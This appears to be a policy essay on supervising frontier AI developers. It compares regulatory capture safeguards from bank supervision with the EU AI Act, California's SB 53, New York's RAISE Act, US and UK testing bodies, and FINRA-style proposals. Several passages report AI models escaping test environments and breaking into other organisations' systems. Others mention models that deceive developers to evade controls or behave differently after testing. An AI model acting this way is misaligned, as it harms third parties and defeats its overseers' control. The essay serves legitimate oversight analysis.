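In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and of damaging start-ups by encouraging state laws. Critics have made the same argument, which is essentially Stigler's theory, about other developers that called for licensing. Companies that can afford to comply have a motive to exaggerate the danger so that rules will stop others from catching up.

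Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported SB 53, a Californian law that exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but a weaker one when it comes to rivals just behind the leaders, which would have to meet the same rules with less money.

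A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they then avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Close supervision could have the same effect without any lobbying. Examiners who learned what good practice looks like from three leading developers might treat an unfamiliar but equally safe method as a weakness.

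Accusing others of seeking regulatory capture can also serve the accuser's interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that warn of capture, since investors and developers who want no rules gain by discrediting those who ask for them. A sensible way to judge a proposal, whoever made it, is by whom it binds and how much it burdens them. Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending would exempt nearly all start-ups, while a licence requirement for every company that trains a large model would deserve much more suspicion.

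### When politicians use the supervisor

Politicians, like companies, can misuse a supervisor's discretion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had privately offered to go easy on unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such conduct would violate the constitutional right to free speech, but did not decide whether it had happened.

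Close supervision makes this kind of pressure easier to apply, because a firm under examination nearly always has unresolved findings that an official could pursue or drop. An AI developer in that position might agree to change how its chatbot discusses the president. The public would probably never learn of the request, and the change could affect what millions of people read.

The US government has already used other powers against a developer during a policy dispute. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measure in a preliminary ruling, finding that it was probably retaliation for the company's public stance.

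Some protections against industry influence make this danger worse. A president who can dismiss the head of the agency can remove someone who favours the companies, but also someone who refuses to punish an enemy. A fixed term protects the head from both the president and the voters. A narrow remit seems more useful. If the law limited examiners to specified catastrophic risks and barred them from considering a model's lawful political speech, a developer could cite that law when refusing an improper request.

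### What each safeguard costs

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills lists measures that other supervisors use against capture, including rotating staff, cooling-off periods, horizontal examinations, overlapping agencies, peer reviews and an appointed devil's advocate. Close supervision is meant to help supervisors know a company well, and nearly all of these measures make that harder.

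The OCC **rotates** the head of each large-bank team to a different bank every five years. When GAO reviewed the agency, its rotation rules covered only managers, about 23% of the large-bank staff, because a union agreement governed the rest. Team leaders had to change jobs after ten years, but could stay at the same bank by taking over another subject.

Rotating examiners would cut short what they learn about a developer and send people who know its secrets to work alongside its rivals. It would also do little about career incentives, because the next developer would be a possible employer too. Five years seems a reasonable limit for team leaders. Specialists could move less often if someone else made the final decisions.

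Some cooling-off periods restrict where former officials can work, and others restrict lobbying. For a year after leaving, heads of the OCC's large-bank teams may not accept pay from a bank they recently supervised. The agency's highest-paid officials may not lobby it for a year, though they may go to work for a bank immediately. The evidence favours restrictions on lobbying, because the effects on comment letters and government contracts involved people who had recently left. The agency loses little expertise under such restrictions.

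A ban on employment costs much more: at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year, an engineer barred from every frontier developer for two years could give up $2 million in pay. Many would never join the agency on those terms. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi warn in *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015) that tighter exit rules could make it harder to keep talented staff. They found that 88% of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later.

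The agency could instead pay former staff during the ban. If a fifth of a 200-person agency left each year, giving each of them a year's pay at that benchmark would cost $40 million a year, which a fee on developers could easily cover.

People hired from industry need a similar rule. The OCC keeps new examiners away from any bank that employed them in the previous two years. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research finding that favouritism towards a former employer fades over time, which supports a temporary bar. But a supervisor of AI developers with ten former OpenAI researchers could not use them at OpenAI while their knowledge of the company was freshest.

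The OCC also reviews the work of examiners who leave for a bank they recently examined. A colleague who covers another bank rereads the examiner's files for signs of undue leniency. One of the 16 reviews between 2015 and 2017 found possible ethics violations. This safeguard is inexpensive and doesn't deter recruits. However, GAO found that the OCC had skipped the review in three other cases where a departing employee had worked on the bank within the previous year.

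Horizontal examinations make it harder for a team to excuse the firm it supervises, because officials from outside the team see the same evidence. They also take time away from each firm's particular problems. If an AI supervisor divided its time as the New York Fed did, a 16-person team would have the equivalent of eight people for work specific to its developer. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile for dangerous-capability tests, which all developers need, but much less so for a security system that only one company uses.

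When two agencies supervise a company, it must influence both to get its way. Banking offers good evidence for this, as federal examiners tend to be stricter than the state examiners they alternate with. But each agency can assume that the other is watching, and the New York Fed and the OCC failed to coordinate over JPMorgan. Two full teams for each of five to ten developers would need 150 to 400 people, and the labour market might struggle to supply even one team. A second team would also double the number of places from which a spy could steal a developer's secrets. A small second agency with the right to repeat selected examinations would provide much of the benefit at lower cost.

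**Peer review** brings in outsiders to judge the supervisor. In 2013 a group of international reviewers questioned why the OCC's vision statement included helping banks to compete, and the agency changed the statement. The reviewers also recommended moving examiners out of banks' offices where practical, partly because examiners could become too familiar with the managers. The OCC began moving them but reversed the policy in 2017, saying it was impractical. Peer review takes up examiners' time only occasionally, so it does little to reduce the depth of supervision, but it depends on the agency wanting to change. Finding independent reviewers for AI would also be difficult, because many academic researchers rely on developers for funding and computing power.

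**A devil's advocate** is a staff member assigned to argue against the team's view, for example by making the best case that a model is too dangerous to release. The role takes a strong examiner away from ordinary work, and colleagues may learn to ignore objections they know someone has to make. Protecting people who really disagree is probably better. OCC examiners can take a dispute to the agency's ombudsman, but not anonymously. One regional Reserve Bank sends a note-taker to the meetings where staff discuss findings, to record any disagreements.

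Good records may be the most cost-effective safeguard against capture. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the files of three bank examinations by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In two of them, examiners had proposed formal findings that never reached the bank, and the files had no record of who dropped them or why. In one examination, the final letter was the ninth version, and OCC policy had required staff to delete the earlier ones. Some examiners said that bank executives sometimes bypassed them and went to senior OCC officials, who did not always tell the examination team.

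The OCC objected that recording its deliberations would take time and lead to fewer examinations. It changed its forms anyway, and since 2022 examiners have had to explain why a proposed finding was left out of the final letter. GAO now counts seven of its nine recommendations as implemented. One of the other two is for managers to check for conflicts of interest before assigning staff. The other is for the OCC to track the informal advice it gives banks, because bankers may earn bonuses for avoiding formal findings and examiners could help them by giving informal advice instead.

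The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's 2026 rule stops examiners from tracking whether banks act on their "supervisory observations". An AI supervisor should instead log every piece of informal advice and every contact from a company executive or politician. An inspector could then compare the log with the final findings. Keeping the log would take very little of the examiners' time with the developer.

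## What can regulators already demand from frontier developers?

The European Union has come closest to creating a supervisor for frontier AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 its officials have had the power to demand a developer's documents, test its models and order it to withdraw them. American states mostly require developers to file reports, and the US federal and British governments test unreleased models only with the companies' consent.

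EU law meets Wills's definition of supervision, which requires both inside information and discretion to act on it, but the EU doesn't yet have enough staff to follow each developer all year. The other regimes meet at most one of these two requirements, or meet both only for a narrow subject.

| Regime | Whom it covers | What developers must send unasked | What officials can demand | Testing models, questioning staff | Penalty |
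|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced | Notice of an advanced model; serious incidents | Documents, model access, safety measures, withdrawal | Can test models; may interview staff in investigations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train above 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Nothing routinely | Neither | Up to $1 million per violation |
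| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Incident reports; ownership details | Whatever the new office's rules add | Neither, as enacted | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US testing agreements | Companies that sign | Nothing by law | Nothing by law | Can test models by agreement | None |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Most companies | Nothing | Documents and written answers | Can take testimony under oath | Court orders, and fines mainly for breaking an earlier order |
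| California and Delaware attorneys general | OpenAI only | Notice of major governance changes | Records of the charity's affairs | Can question officers in an investigation; cannot routinely test models | Court action |
| UK AI Security Institute | Companies that cooperate | Nothing | Nothing | Can test models by agreement | None |

### What the EU's officials can do

The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. It places heavier duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Under Article 55, these providers must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against theft.

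Most leading Western developers, with the notable exception of Meta, have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that details the EU's rules on AI models (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each advanced model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the rules, and the Commission must consider their commitments when it sets a fine.

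All of this is still self-reporting, but the AI Office can check it. Article 91 lets the Commission request any information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office, after consulting a board of member states, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The second ground looks broad enough to justify testing almost any frontier model, even if no one suspects a breach.

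If the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that its new model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, it can ask for the test results and, if these don't resolve the doubt, require access to the model. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, allows access as deep as any employee has, including to the model's trained parameters and source code. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what officials did. Otherwise, the company could see the test questions and might train its next model to pass the same test.

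If the results are alarming, Article 93 lets the Commission request safety measures, or ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request. In urgent cases, it can temporarily block sales before opening formal proceedings if it sees a likely breach and a risk of serious damage. These powers give the EU the range of sanctions that early American bank supervisors lacked.

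For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. But the law uses the previous financial year's revenue, so a developer whose sales had tripled since then would risk at most 1% of its current sales, and it could easily lose more than that by delaying a release.

Officials have weaker powers over people than over documents. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. But Articles 91 to 93 concern information, models and safety measures, and Article 101 does not list refusing an interview as grounds for a fine. These articles also do not let officials sit in on meetings or receive every report written for the board, as bank examiners can, so AI Office officials have to know what to ask for.

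### How the EU has used its powers so far

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues between the AI Office and developers its "first tool of choice", and reserves its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. It has held such dialogues since 2025. They are the closest equivalent in Europe to the ordinary meetings between a bank and its examiners, and are equally private.

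The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI). It asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, after which the company risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

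Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers had not received the safety request because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them. This is a sensible way to use scarce staff, but, as in banking, it leaves outsiders unable to judge the officials. Publishing the subjects and dates of the dialogues would help.

Staff numbers limit how far the AI Office can go beyond dialogue. Virkkunen said in a reply to a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission announced 38 more staff in July. If 40 safety staff covered ten developers and did nothing else, each developer would get four. Even if all the new staff joined the safety unit, each developer would get fewer than eight,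 about half the 15 to 20 suggested earlier for a standing team. The real figure must be lower, since the staff also write guidance and handle smaller providers.

The AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts, most of whom work in universities. They can alert it to risks and carry out evaluations. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, though it can decide how much weight to give such contracts. This rule is a reasonable safeguard against capture, but applying it strictly could exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, because outside evaluators usually gain that experience by working with developers under contract.

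Politics may limit the AI Office as much as staffing does. Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, The Next Web reported. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might also treat AI enforcement as an attack on American commerce. Others want tougher enforcement, including Axel Voss, a German member from the Commission president's party, who has said it is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). To outsiders, an AI Office that delayed a case under threat of tariffs would look much like one the companies had captured.

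### Does the AI Act reach models in testing?

The EU's authority is least certain over what developers do before release, where close supervision could help most. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

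The legal problem is that Article 2 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the drafters never imagined rogue agents escaping during tests, so it is a stretch to say that an escaped agent has entered service.

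Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports a narrower theory from an anonymous Commission official. Under this theory, the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

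Article 2 withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as deliberate testing outside a laboratory to gather data. That definition poorly fits a test that accidentally ended up on somebody else's servers. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. A company that already sells such a model could therefore be in breach because it assessed its development risks poorly, even if the model that escaped was never on sale.

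Scannell could reply that this would make the exemption almost meaningless for the largest companies, since all of them already have models on the market. Recital 25, which is part of the Act's explanation of its purposes, also says that the Act should not apply to product-oriented testing before release. On the wording alone, Scannell seems to have the stronger case for an ordinary test that stays inside the laboratory. The Commission's case is much stronger for harm outside the laboratory, because the exemption exists to protect research, and people attacked by an escaped agent are not part of the research. Only the EU's courts can settle the question.

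Internal use is a separate gap. Developers give new models to their own engineers weeks or months before releasing them. If employees use a model to write the company's everyday software, the company has arguably put it into service, and the exemption for models used only for scientific research would not apply. If they use it only for AI research, the company could argue that the Act does not cover it. That argument would be most plausible for the most worrying use of an unreleased model, which is helping to build its successor.

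By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or slip to January, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Publicly, the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings are the route to a fine, but the Commission must first send the company preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer. By January about half a year will have passed since the companies disclosed the break-ins, which is quick for a competition case but slow for companies that release new models every few months.

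The Scientific Panel told Virkkunen in October that many incidents might be going unreported. Information requests don't solve that problem, because they work best when officials already know what happened.

### California: reports about the company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it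 publishes, but must keep the full version for five years.

Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In Europe, it is unclear whether the rules cover internal use. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessment or to test the model.

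The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophe, but a stolen model or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers and injures nobody might not qualify. The EU's Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act.

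Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said the company's published framework therefore required safeguards against the model working against its developer, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that it had complied with the law.

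The dispute shows that a law of this kind can turn a company's promise into a legal duty, which is a real gain, and let outsiders compare the promise with the release. But the company writes the promise, so vague wording helps it in any later argument, and a developer can lower its risk of a breach by promising less. A bank examiner can enforce a bank's own policies and also tell the bank that they are too weak, but nobody in California has that second power over an AI developer.

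The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that in about ten minutes. Bad publicity and the risk of private lawsuits probably deter large developers more than the fine does.

### New York: an office inside the bank regulator

New York's RAISE Act comes closer to creating a supervisor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that made it similar to California's SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

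The amended law creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. Large developers must register their ownership with the office and pay its running costs. The office will publish annual reports. It can also write rules, so it may be able to demand more than the statute now lists. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

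Unlike banks, developers can't avoid the fees by switching to a friendlier agency. The department already employs people who know how to examine a company, write findings and follow up on them, but it has few who understand frontier models. Its record is mixed. It supervised Signature Bank, one of the three large banks that failed in 2023, and Maria Vullo led it when it allegedly pressured Lloyd's over gun groups.

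For now the office will mainly receive reports. It would become a supervisor if it had examiners, the right to see the material behind the reports, and the authority to order changes. Getting examiners depends mostly on the fees and the department's hiring, but the other two powers might require a new law.

### Washington: access without powers, and powers without access

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department about very large training runs, their safety tests and how they protected their models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the requirement. The revocation, like the recent changes to bank supervision, needed no vote in Congress.

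The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, giving the government access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards. Such access is valuable because testers learn little about what a model could do when it refuses dangerous requests. But no federal statute requires developers to sign, and CAISI cannot order them to delay a release or fix a fault.

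Other parts of the government can compel companies to provide information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, seeking documents about safety incidents, Axios reported. These demands work like subpoenas and can require testimony under oath. But the FTC can use them only to investigate possible breaches of consumer or competition law, and its lawyers do not monitor a company from year to year.

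Export controls are blunter. Bertuzzi reported that US export restrictions had forced the withdrawal of a model based on Anthropic's Mythos because of concerns that it could carry out cyberattacks. The Pentagon also used a power designed for something else when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision that a judge blocked. Federal officials can therefore seriously harm a developer's business, but the officials with that power don't test the models. A supervisor would do both, and would probably have milder options than a ban.

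The White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry on 29 September 2026. The accord is a promise, and the order can only direct agencies to use powers they already have. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still proposing that companies be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

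Federal law has not overridden the state laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Several draft federal bills would override some state rules. If Congress passed one without creating federal powers to replace those rules, the main effect would be to end the only safety reports that frontier developers must submit to any government in the United States.

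### The two attorneys general who oversee OpenAI

OpenAI faces an extra form of oversight because it began as a charity. It is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states protect charitable assets. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit), and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change in return for several commitments.

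OpenAI's directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI also promised to notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance. California's attorney general can require a charity's officers to produce records and answer questions under oath.

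These are continuing powers, and they reach further into the company than SB 53 does. An attorney general who heard that managers had ignored the safety committee could investigate whether OpenAI had broken its commitments. But the powers concern whether the charity controls the company and pursues its charitable purpose. They don't extend to routine tests of models, and charity lawyers would struggle to judge whether the committee was right to approve a release. They also cover only OpenAI, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no charity in control and Google belongs to an ordinary listed company.

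### Britain's access by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has examined many frontier models, although no statute requires companies to cooperate. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not let it test their forthcoming models before release, even though leading companies had promised in November 2023 to work with governments on testing. Access improved as the institute hired skilled researchers. By December 2024, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, considered it the world leader in evaluating frontier models and called its cooperative approach effective. The government was then preparing a frontier AI bill, but the institute still has no compulsory powers.

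The British institute's results compare well with those of officials who were waiting for legal powers. The EU tried for months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June 2026, shortly before the EU could have compelled it. The institute had published its own tests of an early version in April. Companies seem to value an evaluator that can find faults they have missed and has links to the intelligence services, and they may trust it more because it can't fine them.

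The British institute can't insist on a longer test, a different version of the model or a second look after the company has changed something. If it finds a serious fault, it can tell the company, tell ministers or publish. Telling ministers or publishing might make the next company less willing to cooperate, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful even if its staff are independent. A supervisor with a legal right to return would have less to lose by being blunt. The AI Office now has that right, but it would need many more people with the institute's skills to use it well.

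## What supervisors have been proposed for frontier AI?

In June 2026 the US government pushed Anthropic into temporarily switching off its two best models. It used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, because no American agency supervises AI developers. The episode annoyed the companies and made a permanent regulator look more attractive, even to people who had opposed one.

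### The export controls of June 2026

Donald Trump began his second term by promising to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) traces the change of heart to models that find security flaws extremely fast, starting with Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public on safety grounds. In May Kevin Hassett, one of the president's economic advisers, said that companies should release such models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune (2026). (The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States.)

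The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. It directed agencies to set up a process through which developers could choose to give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days (A&O Shearman, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*). The White House had pulled an earlier version after technology executives had already assembled for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026).

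Later that month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its next model, Sol, at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Officials lifted the restrictions on both companies after informal negotiations.

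The officials may have been right about the danger, but the process would have looked much the same if they had been wrong. American export-control law exempts most such decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. A bank examiner who suspects a problem has to follow a set procedure, which leaves a written record for senior officials to check. Anthropic and OpenAI had to bargain instead. Bargaining favors companies with good political connections and lets an administration reward friends or punish critics.

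Export controls allowed the government to respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. A permanent supervisor would have to act nearly as quickly, or officials would use export controls again.

### A government supervisor

Wills would first have a legislature ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Permission to train large models would then give officials the leverage that a charter gives bank examiners.

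Developers would send officials regular reports, and the officials could follow up on anything worrying. For instance, they might learn that a company's engineers were already using an unreleased model far better at hacking than anything on sale. Today the company alone would decide how to respond. A supervisor could delay the release, or stage it so that hospitals and power companies had time to strengthen their defences.

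The ban takes effect before a developer has trained its model, when nobody yet knows what the model can do. Supervisors would therefore have to follow many training runs that turned out to be harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid some of this difficulty by applying the duties to companies that spend heavily on research, whatever they are training. Wills also worries that a supervisor's remit would gradually expand, adding to the burden on companies and distracting officials from the worst risks.

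A government supervisor's leaders would be political appointees or answer to them. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that Congress no longer has a reason to prefer one agency over another for its formal independence, because each will follow the party in power.

### Why a drug-style licence fits badly

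Hassett's comparison with medicines has a long history in AI policy. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined it closely. They call what the FDA does "approval regulation", in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

Testing and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. A company runs better trials because it needs the regulator's approval, and the regulator can insist on good methods because it reads the results. A drug company also behaves well because most of its future profit depends on medicines that the regulator has yet to approve. Frontier developers similarly depend on future products, since each new model quickly replaces the last.

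Approval also works for medicines because a drug is a particular molecule that stays the same for every patient. An AI model can change after approval. Its developer can retrain it slightly, or a customer can connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. Requiring approval for every update would create an enormous queue, but requiring it for none would let a company get a low-risk version approved and then make it more capable.

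Doctors also know most of what can go wrong with a medicine. Researchers have measured liver damage for decades, and a trial with thousands of patients will show how often it happens. Nobody can put a reliable probability on many of the harms feared from AI, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American financial authorities ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not imagine a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike a medicine, a model may also behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

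An unreleased model can do more harm than an unapproved drug on a shelf, because a spy could steal it or it could escape from a test environment, as models did in the summer of 2026. A licence required only for release would miss those risks, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should also need approval for large training runs. That would bring the scheme close to Wills's.

Even the FDA struggles to oversee drugs after approving them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. This is a strong argument for a regulator that keeps monitoring what it has approved.

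They do not regard their objections as fatal. Approval would be easier to enforce if there were few developers, or if training runs were so large that data centre owners would notice them. Better tests would help too. For now, a licence seems more defensible if it covers a short list of specific dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, than if it certifies that a model is safe in general.

### FINRA and the industry-run alternative

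FINRA, the model for the most popular American proposals, regulates the firms that buy and sell securities for the public. It is a private organisation, but firms that deal with the public generally have to join and fund it. It writes legally binding rules for its members, checks that they comply and punishes violations. The SEC, a government agency, can change or remove those rules. A firm that objects to a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Congress has set up similar bodies, known as self-regulatory organisations, for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

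FINRA's record as a supervisor is mixed. In 2009 a committee appointed by its board reported that FINRA had missed opportunities to uncover the huge frauds run by Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. Several sources had warned about the certificates of deposit that Stanford was selling, but staff doubted whether these were securities and so within FINRA's remit. The Wirecard fraud was also partly outside what the regulator saw as its remit.

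The most detailed AI version is the one Thomas proposed in April 2026. Every company with a model above the compute threshold would have to join. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests.

If the supervising agency thought that developers were guarding their models' parameters poorly, it could order the industry body to propose a rule by a fixed date. The body's technical staff would draft the rule, its board would approve it, and the agency would accept it or send it back. If the proposal was late or inadequate, the agency could write the rule itself. Without that threat, the industry's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop.

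The body's examiners would audit each developer from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Models used only inside a company would also have to pass safety tests. If a company contested a finding, the two sides would try to settle. If they couldn't, the dispute could go to formal adjudication, then to the board, the supervising agency and a federal court. These are sensible protections for the company, but a determined developer might use them to keep arguing until the model was obsolete, so any restriction on the model would need to stay in force during the appeal.

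The law may make it difficult for a private body to impose the toughest restrictions quickly. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Thomas would leave large fines and suspensions of released models to the agency, which seems to fit that ruling.

The agency would also approve the body's budget and could veto people elected to its board. Thomas considers several existing agencies and finds fault with all of them. The SEC knows how to oversee an industry body but cannot judge whether a model could help make a weapon. A new agency might take years to create. Thomas would instead build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, and separate its evaluators from the standards institute that houses it.

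### Who controls the board

FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who have no significant business ties to its members, and 10 from the industry. The industry would win a vote if two public governors sided with it. Thomas would keep a similar balance for AI, with independent governors outnumbering industry ones by two or three. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them, which would protect them from the president.

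New independent governors would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones, which is meant to select people the industry respects. But with 10 industry governors, any five could block a candidate they considered too strict. A deadline would help. If the two groups had not agreed on anyone after, say, 90 days, the nominating committee's first choice could take the seat.

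FINRA also has about 3,000 member firms, so no single broker matters much to it. An AI body would have perhaps five to ten members, and two or three of them could dominate the industry's seats. Thomas expects rivalry to keep the members honest, because some company will always gain from enforcing a rule that burdens its competitors more. Rivalry should work for a rule on guarding model parameters, for example, because some companies already guard theirs better than others. It is much less likely to work for rules that would slow everyone down, because all the members would gain from weakening those rules.

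The supervisor's funding raises a similar concern. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A 0.3% levy on $200 billion of spending would raise $600 million, the top of the range estimated earlier for supervising five to ten developers.

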